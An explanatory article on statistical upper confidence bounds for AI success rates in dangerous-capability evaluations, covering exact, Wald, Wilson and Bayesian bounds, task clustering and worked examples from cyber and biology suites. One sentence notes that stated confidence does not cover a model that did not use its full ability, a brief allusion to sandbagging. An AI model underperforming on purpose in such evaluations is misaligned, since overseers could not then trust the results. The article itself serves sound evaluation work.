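# Confidence bounds on AI task success rates from small suites and few trials

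## Tasks, trials and the success rates a small suite can measure

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or designing a pathogen. AI developers and government institutes run them around a model's release and use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs. The evaluator gives the model a task, which is one problem with a rule for scoring success or failure, and lets it try several times. Each independent run is a trial, also called an attempt or rollout. The set of tasks for one capability is a suite. A trigger is the success rate at which a developer or regulator has said that further action follows.

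Developers often want to report that a model's success rate is below the trigger. A suite with few tasks, each run a handful of times, gives only a rough estimate of that rate, so the estimate can be below the trigger when the true rate is not. Running more trials on the same tasks only partly solves this problem, because it provides no information about tasks outside the suite.

### Why the suites are small

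Tasks that would take an expert hours to complete also take experts hours to write. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built by experts. The hosts, services and vulnerabilities in each network form a chain of attacks that the model has to complete in order. In AISI's May 2026 results, which cover two ranges, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

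Running the tasks is also expensive. One attempt on the 32-step "The Last Ones" can use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). For three older models, AISI averaged the results of 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 runs up to 100 million. AISI has also released optstop, an open-source tool that it says keeps running trials where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

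Biology suites can be smaller still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers two long virology tasks that the company developed with three outside organisations. It also covers one RNA design task, with eight attempts per model. Each attempt had a graphics processor, a million tokens and two hours of tool use. Anthropic sent the output to its partner on the task, Dyno Therapeutics, for grading.

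Software exploitation allows larger suites. In the same document, Anthropic reports five trials on each of 50 categories of crash in the Firefox browser, and five trials in each of two set-ups on 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. ExploitGym, a public benchmark that Anthropic also ran, has 869 tasks because its builders could draw on existing records of software bugs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI has a suite of 95 narrow tasks in addition to its ranges. Small suites are therefore typical of long, realistic tasks rather than of the whole field. Unfortunately, those are also the tasks that most resemble the harm people worry about.

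### The two-level model

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe such data with a two-level model. At the upper level, each task is drawn from a wide population of tasks, and task i has a fixed but unknown success probability p_i. At the lower level, each trial on task i succeeds with probability p_i, independently of all other trials. If C_i of n trials on task i succeed, the observed rate C_i/n estimates p_i. With n = 5 the estimate is coarse, since it can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%.

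The same model can succeed at a task on one trial and fail on the next, mostly because a language model picks each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. In a long task, one different token near the start can lead to a different command, then a different file, then a different bug to work on. The environment can also vary, for instance when a simulated user answers differently, and Milletarì and Kundu count this as part of the same random process.

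Evaluators can reduce the first kind of randomness by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this merely to get steadier scores, because it changes what the evaluation measures. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true/false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from one third to one across the questions, for an average of two thirds. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if its chance was below, which raises the average to three quarters. Lowering the temperature to zero can also hide ability, since a model with a 30% chance on each such question would then score zero.

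A model's success probability also depends on its tools, instructions and budget. AISI found that raising the cap on computation changes the capability that an evaluation measures. On the Chrome vulnerabilities, Anthropic compared a plain set-up with one that prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. The model reached an average of 12.61 of 16 intermediate goals with this prompting, compared with 11.80 without it. Anthropic's headline count of 222 full exploits in 410 runs pools the two set-ups, so it estimates an average across both rather than the success rate in either.

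### One task, one suite, all tasks

Three different success rates appear in the two-level model. The first is p_i, for a single task. The second is the fixed-suite rate, the model's true average success probability over exactly the m tasks in the suite:

fixed-suite rate = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_m) / m

The third is the task-population rate, the same average taken over the wider range of tasks the suite is meant to represent. All three concern success on a single trial, unlike pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k trials on a task succeeds, averaged over tasks.

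Milletarì and Kundu give a toy population that keeps the three apart. Three quarters of its tasks are hard, with a success probability of 0.2, and one quarter are easy, with a success probability of 0.8. The task-population rate is therefore 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Now let an evaluator draw four tasks at random from this population (the four-task suite is an addition to their example). The fixed-suite rate depends on the luck of that draw:

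| Hard tasks among the four | Chance of this suite | Fixed-suite rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.6% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 42.2% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.80 |

Suppose the trigger is 30% and the evaluator gets the suite in the top row. A few trials per task give a noisy result. With a million trials per task, the evaluator would be almost certain that each p_i is 0.2 and that the fixed-suite rate is 0.20. That rate is correct for those four tasks, but it is 15 percentage points below the population rate, which is above the trigger. More trials would not reveal the error, because they give no information about tasks the evaluator never ran. More tasks would help, because the chance of drawing only hard ones falls to 5.6% in a suite of ten.

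In Miller's version of the argument, the score on a question is the sum of an average specific to that question and a random part with mean zero. Averaging repeated answers shrinks the random part but doesn't change the differences between questions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in its 2026 guidance. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. These correspond to the fixed-suite rate and the task-population rate. The paper analyses 22 language models on three benchmarks, and NIST's summary of it, *New Report*, notes that the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection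 of questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

An average reveals little about the individual p_i, as an example in the same summary shows. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and one about formal fallacies. The models were more consistent from one attempt to the next on the table questions than on the fallacy questions, but their success rates varied more from one table question to another.

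The wording of the developer's or regulator's trigger determines which of the two averages matters. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on its two virology tasks as notable. That level refers to those two tasks, so the average over the fixed suite is the right one to estimate, and more trials are useful. But the tasks inform a policy threshold that concerns whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and deploy a biological or chemical weapon. For that threshold, the relevant average is the task-population rate, which is much harder to bound.

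The calculation above also relies on the stronger assumption that tasks are drawn at random from the population. In practice, evaluators pick tasks deliberately, and often pick related ones. Milletarì and Kundu state that random drawing is a modelling assumption and that further attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### "Below the trigger, with 95% confidence"

The claim examined from here on has the form "the rate is below the trigger, with 95% confidence". Published evaluations rarely put it so crisply, but they do reason in this direction. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, an internal test built from engineering problems that its staff had solved, and counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as further evidence that the model cannot replace them. (The company gives more weight to its daily experience of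 using the model.)

Statisticians make such a claim precise with an upper confidence bound, a number U that a fixed rule computes from the data. The rule's coverage is the share of repetitions of the test in which U is at or above the true rate. For a 95% bound, coverage must be at least 95% whatever the true rate is.

The evaluator then declares the model below the trigger only if U is below the trigger. If the true rate is at or above the trigger, that declaration is a false clearance, which can happen only if U falls below the true rate. A valid 95% rule allows this in at most 5% of repetitions. The bound is one-sided because only this error matters for the claim. A two-sided 95% interval usually splits its 5% error allowance between the two ends, so its upper end is a 97.5% bound, which is stricter than the claim requires.

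The 95% attached to an upper bound describes how often the method's bounds would be above the true rate over many tests. It is not the probability that this model's rate is below a particular bound of, say, 18%, because the rate is a fixed number and that bound is either above it or not. Calculating a probability for this model would also require a judgement of how plausible the various rates were before the test. The 95% does not account for a faulty grader or a model that did not use its full ability.

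A repetition also runs the same tasks again for the fixed-suite rate, but draws and runs new tasks for the task-population rate. A bound that is valid for the first rate can therefore fall far short of its stated coverage for the second. In the four-task example, suppose a bound has exactly 95% coverage of the fixed-suite rate, and the evaluator runs so many trials that the bound almost equals that rate. The bound would miss the task-population rate of 35% every time all four tasks were hard, and in 5% of the cases with three hard tasks. Its coverage of the task-population rate would be about 66%.

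A test can fail to show that a success rate is high without showing that it is low. Suppose a model succeeds once in ten trials of one task, and the trigger is a 20% success rate. If the true rate were exactly 20%, at least one success would occur 89% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the rate exceeds 20%. But one success or none would occur 38% of the time, so the result is also little evidence that the rate is below 20%. A true rate of 1% would produce at least one success in about 10% of repetitions, and a true rate of 35% would produce one or none in about 9%, so ten trials are too few to distinguish these rates with much confidence.

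"We found no evidence that the model reaches the trigger" is a weak statement because it gets easier to make with less testing. A developer who ran no trials could make it truthfully. If the developer must instead show that an upper confidence bound is below the trigger, too little testing rules out the claim, because at a given observed rate, less data generally means a higher bound.

### An invented data set

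The numbers that follow are invented, and the later calculations return to them. An evaluator runs a suite of ten tasks with five trials on each. The model never succeeds on eight of the tasks, succeeds once on the ninth and succeeds four times on the tenth:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 4

The model succeeded in 5 of 50 trials, an observed average of 10%. The developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below the 20% trigger, but has not yet specified whether this is the rate on these ten tasks or on the wider range of tasks they represent.

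## Exact binomial bounds and the alternatives near zero

The quickest way to bound the success rate behind the invented data is to treat all 50 trials as independent runs with the same success probability p. The number of successes, X, then follows a binomial distribution, and the upper confidence bound is a standard calculation. This assumption is sound for repeated trials of a single task but doubtful for the invented suite, where four of the five successes came from one task. Any bound computed this way from 5 successes in 50 trials is therefore provisional until the evaluator accounts for that clustering.

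### Testing one rate at a time

The standard calculation comes from *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934), which starts from the point that a single estimate is of little use without a measure of its reliability. Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) describes it as by far the most widely used exact interval.

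The one-sided version tests candidate rates one at a time. For the model that succeeded once in ten trials of one task, a true rate of 20% would give a 38% chance of one success or none, so the result is no reason to reject 20%. That chance falls to 15% at a true rate of 30%, to 5% at 39.4%, and below 5% at any higher rate. The evaluator rejects the rates above 39.4%, and the largest remaining rate, 39.4%, is the upper confidence bound. Statisticians call this procedure inverting a test.

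For x successes in n trials, the bound U is the value of p at which P(X ≤ x) equals 5%:

Σ C(n, k) · U^k · (1 − U)^(n−k) = 0.05, summed over k = 0, 1, …, x

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials succeed. The left side falls steadily as U rises, so there is exactly one solution. (If every trial succeeds, the bound is simply 100%.)

The bound has at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate p is. It falls below p exactly when the observed count x is so low that P(X ≤ x), calculated at p, is under 5%. Let x* be the highest such count. The probability that the bound falls below p is then P(X ≤ x*), which is under 5% by the definition of x*. If no count is low enough, the bound never falls below p.

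Software usually finds U from the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

U = the 95th percentile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

To see why, suppose we draw a uniform random number between 0 and 1 for each of n trials and count the trial as a success if its number is below p. The number of successes is binomial. It is x or fewer exactly when the (x + 1)th smallest draw is above p, and that draw follows a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution. The solution of the equation is therefore the value of p that this draw exceeds 5% of the time. In a spreadsheet, the formula is BETA.INV(0.95, x+1, n−x).

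For the invented data, 5 successes in 50 trials, the bound is 19.9%. The developer could therefore claim that the rate is below the 20% trigger, but only barely, and only if the trials are exchangeable. At a true rate of exactly 20%, five or fewer successes would occur in 4.8% of repetitions. With one more success, the bound would have been 22.3% and the developer could not have made the claim.

### No successes at all

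With zero successes the equation reduces to (1 − U)^n = 0.05, because the only outcome to consider is that every trial fails. Its solution is

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five failures in five trials of one task give a 95% upper bound of 45% on the model's success rate. Ten failures in ten trials lower the bound to 26%, and fifty in fifty lower it to 5.8%. Five straight failures therefore do not rule out a 40% chance of success on each trial at the 95% confidence level.

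Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, U is about 1 − e^(−3.0/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. This shortcut, known as the "rule of three", is common in medicine, where it is applied to complications that nobody has seen yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged doctors and surgeons to keep it in mind whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They credited the formula to Hanley, whose 1983 paper with Lippman-Hand is a standard reference. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, summarise the 1983 paper as a warning that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

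Eypasch and colleagues gave the 3/n rule for n above 30. It yields 10% at n = 30, 30% at n = 10 and 60% at n = 5, compared with 9.5%, 26% and 45% from the full formula. Because the rule's bound is always slightly too high, using it can't falsely clear a system that the full formula would have rejected, but there is no reason to use it for suites with five or ten trials.

The 45% bound applies to one task chosen before the test. In the invented data, eight tasks have no successes in five trials, but we have much less than 95% confidence that the model's true rate is below 45% on all eight. If all ten tasks had a true rate just above 45%, each would have nearly a 5% chance of producing no successes, and the chance that at least one did would be about 40%.

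Colombi and colleagues study this problem in general, including for species that biologists have not yet seen at any of their sites. In the simpler of their two settings, M categories have independent binomial counts, as do M tasks with n trials each. The simplest valid correction divides the 5% error allowance by M. For large n, this turns the rule of three into ln(M/0.05)/n. For ten tasks with five trials each, the exact bound is 1 − 0.005^(1/5), or 65%. The correction has to count all ten tasks rather than only the eight with no successes, because the data determined which eight those were. Colombi and colleagues warn that correcting only for the unseen categories loses coverage.

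### One-sided bounds and two-sided intervals

Evaluators often report a two-sided interval rather than an upper bound. A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval consists of two one-sided bounds. Its upper end is the rate at which P(X ≤ x) equals 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which P(X ≥ x) equals 2.5%. Scholz gives the general argument that if each bound misses at most 2.5% of the time, the two together miss at most 5% of the time. The upper end alone is therefore a 97.5% upper bound.

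For 5 successes in 50 trials, the two-sided interval runs from 3.3% to 21.8%. Its upper end is above the 20% trigger, but the one-sided 95% bound of 19.9% is below it, so whether the developer can make the claim depends on which one the evaluation plan specified. With zero successes, the two-sided upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n for large n. For ten failures in ten trials, this gives 31%, compared with 26% for the one-sided bound.

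The evaluator has to choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval before seeing the data. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, started treating some results as a special case in June 2004 but stopped in August 2007 because the intervals no longer had 95% coverage for some true rates. Suppose an evaluator runs ten trials and normally reports a two-sided interval, but switches to the one-sided bound of 25.9% when there are no successes. If the true rate is 26.0%, the interval lies entirely below it when no trial succeeds (4.9% of repetitions) and entirely above it when six or more succeed (2.4%), so it misses the true rate 7.3% of the time.

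AISI's "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack with 32 steps, is a real case in which the binomial calculation fits well, because it is a single task that the model attempts repeatedly. AISI reported 3 full completions in 10 attempts in April 2026. In May the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. The exact intervals are wide:

| Completions | Observed rate | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper bound |
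|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (April) | 30% | 7% to 65% | 61% |
| 6 of 10 (May) | 60% | 26% to 88% | 85% |

These intervals are for the success rate on this one range, at the token budget AISI allowed. They overlap heavily, so the two results are weak evidence that the underlying rate rose. Shuffling the nine completions at random between the two sets of ten attempts would, 37% of the time, produce a split at least as uneven as three and six.

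Small tests are much better at showing that a model often succeeds than at ruling it out. The May result shows that the model's true rate is above 20%, because a model with a 20% rate would complete the range six or more times in ten attempts only 0.6% of the time. Ten attempts could never have shown with 95% confidence that the rate is below 20%, since even ten failures would leave the upper bound at 26%.

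### Why the usual error bar collapses

The error bar in most textbooks is simpler than the exact interval. It takes the observed rate p̂ = x/n and adds and subtracts a multiple of its standard error:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n )

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. When the observed success rate p̂ is 0, the standard error is also zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% regardless of the number of trials.

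The collapse happens because the formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, p̂, in place of the unknown true rate. If the true rate is 20%, the observed rate in ten trials has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. But if all ten trials fail, p̂ is zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never succeed.

Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results many times, fail in the same way, because resampling ten failures always gives ten failures. Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997), in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, noted that the common approximations cannot be used for clinical studies without adverse events, and that such studies seldom report an interval.

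Suppose the trigger is a 20% success rate and the model's true rate is exactly 20%. If all ten trials fail, the one-sided Wald bound, which uses 1.645 in place of 1.96, is 0%, and the developer would declare the model below the trigger. This would happen in 10.7% of repetitions, more than twice the 5% false clearance rate that the developer would be claiming. The false clearance rate can also be too high when some trials succeed. With 50 trials, the Wald bound is 17.0% after five successes and 19.6% after six, so the model passes in both cases. A model exactly at the trigger would have six or fewer successes in 10.3% of repetitions.

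Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the actual coverage of the nominal 95% Wald interval and showed that more trials do not reliably improve it. For a true rate of 20%, coverage is 94.6% with 30 trials and 92.8% with 98. For a true rate of 0.5%, it climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the interval around a single success, a common result at that rate, just reaches 0.5% with 591 trials and stops just short with 592. Brown and colleagues also point out that for any fixed number of trials, coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches zero, because nearly every test of a model with a rate that low ends with no successes and an interval of zero width.

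### Bowyer and colleagues' simulation

Several recent works on language-model evaluation still recommend or use the Wald interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), argue against it for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. One of their real examples is a 20-question benchmark in which a model must spell out strings using 26 tools that each type one letter. Some of the Wald intervals for this benchmark have zero width, and others extend past 0% or 100%. With ten trials, the lower end of a Wald interval is negative after one or two successes.

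Bowyer and colleagues' main evidence is a set of simulations, in which they set the true success rate and counted how often each interval contained it (its coverage). The simplest simulation assumes independent questions. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. For every data set they computed Wald, bootstrap, Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, each at 100 nominal levels between 80% and 99.5%. They repeated all of this five times with new random seeds, and the standard errors of the coverage figures were about 0.1 percentage points or less.

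The Wald and bootstrap intervals had too little coverage. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage even in the small data sets. Bowyer and colleagues recommend these two and prefer Wilson to Clopper-Pearson, which they consider too wide.

When all true rates are equally likely, as in this design, every number of successes from 0 to n is equally likely too, so on average a fraction 2/(n + 1) of the data sets have either no successes or no failures. The Wald interval has zero width for these data sets and misses the true rate. Its average coverage therefore cannot exceed 50% with 3 questions, about 82% with 10 or about 94% with 30, at any nominal level.

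The evidence against the Wald interval is very strong, but the evidence for the Bayesian interval is weaker than it looks. The simulation drew the true rates from the same distribution that the Bayesian interval assumes, which guarantees that a 95% interval has 95% average coverage at any sample size.

Bowyer and colleagues knew about the issue and ran further tests. In three of them, the true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, and the Bayesian intervals were too wide when data was scarce. In others, they fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95%. These tests make the recommendation more convincing as general advice on error bars. But they were tests of two-sided intervals, and a safety trigger needs an upper bound.

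### Wilson and Bayesian bounds near a trigger

The Wilson interval repairs the Wald interval by using a better standard error. It contains every candidate rate p for which the observed rate lies within z standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p rather than from p̂. The upper limit is

U = [ x + z²/2 + z · √( n·p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4 ) ] / (n + z²)

with z = 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. After zero successes this simplifies to z²/(n + z²), or about 2.7/(n + 2.7), so the bound no longer collapses. It is still an approximation, because it replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve.

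A Bayesian bound starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each success rate was before the test. Under a uniform prior, all rates from 0% to 100% are equally plausible. After x successes in n trials, the distribution becomes Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1), and the upper bound is its 95th percentile. The exact bound is the 95th percentile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). The uniform-prior bound is therefore slightly lower than the exact bound, and equals the exact bound that would result from one more failed trial.

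| Successes | Exact | Bayesian, uniform prior | Wilson | Wald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 45.1% | 39.3% | 35.1% | 0% |
| 0 of 10 | 25.9% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 0% |
| 0 of 50 | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 5 of 50 | 19.9% | 19.5% | 19.2% | 17.0% |

All the figures are one-sided 95% upper bounds. With 50 trials, the first three methods nearly agree. With five or ten trials and no successes, they differ by several percentage points, which can change the decision.

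Suppose the trigger were 23% and the model failed all ten trials. The Wilson bound of 21% would clear the model, but the exact bound of 26% and the uniform-prior bound of 24% would not. A model whose true rate is exactly 23% fails all ten trials 7.3% of the time, so the Wilson bound would falsely clear it more often than the 5% limit allows. For true rates just above 21.3%, the Wilson bound is below the true rate 9.1% of the time. The uniform-prior bound does better but still exceeds the 5% limit, since it is below the true rate 6.6% of the time for true rates just above 23.8%.

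With one more trial, and all eleven failing, the Wilson bound is 19.7%, so the developer could claim that the model is below the 20% trigger. A model with a true success rate of 20% would pass this test 8.6% of the time.

The choice of prior can matter even more. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or one based on the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2). Statisticians regard both the Jeffreys and uniform priors as noninformative, but the Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. After ten failures in ten trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound from the Jeffreys prior is 17%. This is below the 20% trigger, so a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten trials, and so pass, 10.7% of the time.

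After those ten failures, the probability that the success rate is above 20% is 3.2% under the Jeffreys prior and 8.6% under the uniform prior. An evaluator who requires this probability to be less than 5% would clear the model under the Jeffreys prior but not under the uniform prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the general point that different noninformative priors can give conflicting advice when the event has not yet occurred.

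Brown and colleagues found that the upper limit of the Jeffreys interval after zero successes is too small, which causes a deep drop in coverage near zero. They suggested replacing that limit with the Clopper-Pearson limit, 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where α is the total error allowance of the two-sided interval. So when a model never succeeds, the repaired Jeffreys interval takes its upper limit from the exact method.

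### Average coverage and guaranteed coverage

The disagreement over methods comes mostly from two different requirements for coverage. The traditional requirement, which Agresti and Min (2001) state in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, is that coverage be at least the nominal level at every possible true rate. Clopper-Pearson meets it. The looser requirement is that coverage be close to 95% on average over the possible rates, even if it is lower at some of them. Wilson and the Bayesian intervals do well by that standard.

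There is a good case for requiring 95% coverage only on average. The number of successes is a whole number, so a method whose coverage never falls below 95% must exceed 95% for most true rates, often by a lot. With ten trials and a true rate of 20%, the exact upper bound is always above the true rate, because its lowest possible value is 26%. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless someone demands strict adherence to the stated coverage. A developer who uses it may have to pay for extra trials or keep restrictions on a model that doesn't need them. Wilson is a sensible choice for a chart comparing twenty models' scores, where an interval that is slightly too narrow for some of them does little harm.

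*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* goes further and argues that evaluators should be candid rather than conservative. They should build everything known beforehand into the prior and report the whole resulting distribution, because a deliberately cautious bound can mislead people who use it in later calculations. This approach is attractive for a developer's private decisions, since results from earlier models and easier tasks are real information that the exact bound ignores. But Bowyer and colleagues note that a subjective prior can be arbitrary and can bias the result. That is a serious problem when the company choosing the prior also wants to release the model.

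Guaranteed coverage is the better requirement for a public claim about a safety trigger. The tested model has one true rate, and the dangerous case is that this rate is at or slightly above the trigger. Extra coverage at 2% or 70% does not reduce false clearances when the true rate is near the trigger. A developer who can choose the number of trials could also pick a number for which an approximate method is lenient, such as the eleven trials in the Wilson example. Thulin reports that some regulatory authorities require exact intervals because their coverage cannot fall below the stated level.

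The criticism that Clopper-Pearson is wastefully conservative also applies mainly to two-sided intervals. Brown and colleagues mention that better exact intervals exist, and Agresti and Min get them by inverting a single two-sided test instead of two one-sided ones. The one-sided 95% upper bound can't be tightened without losing coverage, as long as the bound never decreases when the number of successes increases. Suppose another such method gave a smaller upper bound than Clopper-Pearson for some count x. It would miss any true rate between the two bounds whenever the model had x successes or fewer. At any rate below the Clopper-Pearson bound, this happens more than 5% of the time, so the other method would lack 95% coverage.

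Advice about two-sided intervals also may not apply to one-sided bounds because of skewness. When the true rate is far from 50%, the distribution of the observed rate is skewed. The resulting errors at the two ends of a two-sided interval can partly offset each other, but a one-sided bound has only one end. Brown and colleagues say that for one-sided intervals, the error from skewness can be larger than the error from counting in whole numbers. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) also says that skewness may make one-sided intervals harder to construct.

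An evaluator can also check any method directly. For a given number of trials and a given trigger, each method sets a maximum number of successes with which the model still passes. The false clearance rate is highest when the true success rate is exactly at the trigger, so the evaluator only needs to calculate the chance of passing at that rate. With 50 trials and a 20% trigger, the exact, Wilson and uniform-prior bounds all allow up to five successes, which gives a worst-case false clearance rate of 4.8%. The Wald bound allows up to six, which gives a worst-case rate of 10.3%.

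For the invented data, the choice among the three better methods makes no difference, so using the exact bound does not disadvantage the developer. The 4.8% figure depends on the binomial model. Thulin observes that the binomial distribution is unusual in that analysts can often be sure it describes their data accurately. That is plausible for ten attempts at one cyber range, but much less so for 50 trials spread over ten tasks of very different difficulty, where the exact bound is only 0.1 percentage points below the trigger.

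## Repeated trials of the same task

The pooled bound of 19.9% for the invented data gives a fifth trial of an old task the same weight as a first trial of a new one. This is acceptable for bounding the fixed-suite rate, but not the task-population rate. Four of the five successes came from the tenth task. If the evaluator had instead picked a tenth task that the model always failed, the result would have been 1 success in 50 trials and the pooled bound 9.1%.

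### Two sources of variance

In the two-level model, the suite has m tasks drawn at random from a population, with n trials on each. The observed success rate on task i differs from the task-population rate μ because the task's success probability p_i differs from μ and because the trial outcomes vary by chance. The variance of p_i across the population is τ². Chance in the trials adds a variance of p_i(1 − p_i)/n, which averages w/n across the population, where w is the population average of p_i(1 − p_i).

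Luck averages out to zero on every task, whether easy or hard, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add. Averaging over m independent tasks then divides the total by m:

variance of the suite average = (τ² + w/n) / m

Miller derives this formula from the law of total variance, as do Milletarì and Kundu. Running more trials per task shrinks only the w/n term, while adding tasks shrinks both terms.

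In the toy population, three quarters of the tasks are hard (20% success) and one quarter are easy (80%), so the between-task variance τ² is 0.0675 and the average within-task variance w is 0.16. With ten tasks and one trial each, the standard error of the suite average is 15 percentage points. Five trials per task reduce it to 10 points, and no number of trials can reduce it below 8.2.

### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

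Two trials on the same task have the same p_i, so their outcomes tend to agree. Their covariance is τ², and the variance of a single trial is τ² + w, which equals μ(1 − μ). The ratio of the two is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = τ² / (τ² + w)

It is 0 if all tasks are equally hard, and 1 if the model always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. The variance formula can then be rewritten as

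variance of the suite average = [ μ(1 − μ) / (m·n) ] × [ 1 + (n − 1) × ICC ]

The first bracket is the variance that m × n independent trials would have. The second is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates that variance. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would estimate μ equally well. With an ICC of 1, the design effect is n, so each task counts as one trial no matter how often the evaluator repeats it.

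Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and analysed 20 trials of each. The average success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 trials as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct calculation gave 7.3, which is 2.9 times as large. Tasks drawn this way have an ICC of one third, so the formula predicts a factor of √(1 + 19/3), or 2.7. When they added more trials of the same 20 tasks, the standard error that assumed independence kept shrinking, but the correct one barely changed.

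### The invented data

The ten observed rates in the invented data (eight of 0%, one of 20% and one of 80%) have a sample variance of 0.0644. This variance estimates τ² + w/n rather than τ² alone, because chance variation across trials also spreads the observed rates.

To estimate w, we calculate p̂(1 − p̂) × n/(n − 1) for each task and average the results. (The last factor corrects for using the observed rate in place of the true one.) The ninth and tenth tasks each give 0.2 × 0.8 × 5/4 = 0.2 and the others give zero, so the average is 0.04. The estimate of τ² is therefore 0.0644 − 0.04/5 = 0.0564, and

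ICC = 0.0564 / (0.0564 + 0.04) = 0.59

design effect = 1 + 4 × 0.59 = 3.3

effective sample size = 50 / 3.3 = 15

The 50 trials give about as much information as 15 independent ones. Running more trials on the same ten tasks could raise that to only about 17, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of tasks divided by the intraclass correlation (ICC).

Two simple methods turn this into an upper bound on the task-population rate. The t interval treats the ten observed rates as ten measurements. Their standard error is √(0.0644/10), or 8.0 percentage points, and the one-sided 95% multiplier for ten measurements is 1.83, so the bound is 10% + 1.83 × 8.0%, or about 25%. The second method applies the exact binomial bound to the effective sample, as if the model had succeeded in 1.5 of 15 trials. The beta formula for this bound accepts fractions and gives about 32%.

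Both bounds are above the 20% trigger, so the developer can't claim with 95% confidence that the model's success rate on the wider range of tasks is below 20%.

The ICC estimate depends almost entirely on the tenth task. If the model had failed all five trials of that task, leaving one success in 50, the estimated ICC would have been zero. A single success always gives an estimate of zero, however many tasks and trials there are, because there is no second success to compare it with. An evaluator who then applied the formulas mechanically would get a design effect of 1 and report the pooled bound of 9.1%.

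### Why pooling is valid for the fixed suite

Estimating the fixed-suite rate involves no uncertainty from sampling easy or hard tasks. The binomial calculation still assumes a single success probability, though, and the ten tasks have different ones. This mismatch makes the pooled bound conservative, but it remains valid.

The number of successes in N = m × n trials has variance

N·p̄(1 − p̄) − n · Σ(p_i − p̄)²

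where p̄ is the fixed-suite rate. The first term is the binomial variance, and differences between tasks can only reduce it. In the extreme case, where the model always succeeds on two tasks and always fails on the other eight, every repetition gives exactly ten successes.

Suppose N trials are independent and their success probabilities average p̄. A theorem Wassily Hoeffding published in 1956 shows that, for any whole number c that is at most N·p̄ − 1, the probability of c or fewer successes is no higher than it would be if every trial had success probability p̄. A smaller variance doesn't by itself guarantee that such low counts are rarer.

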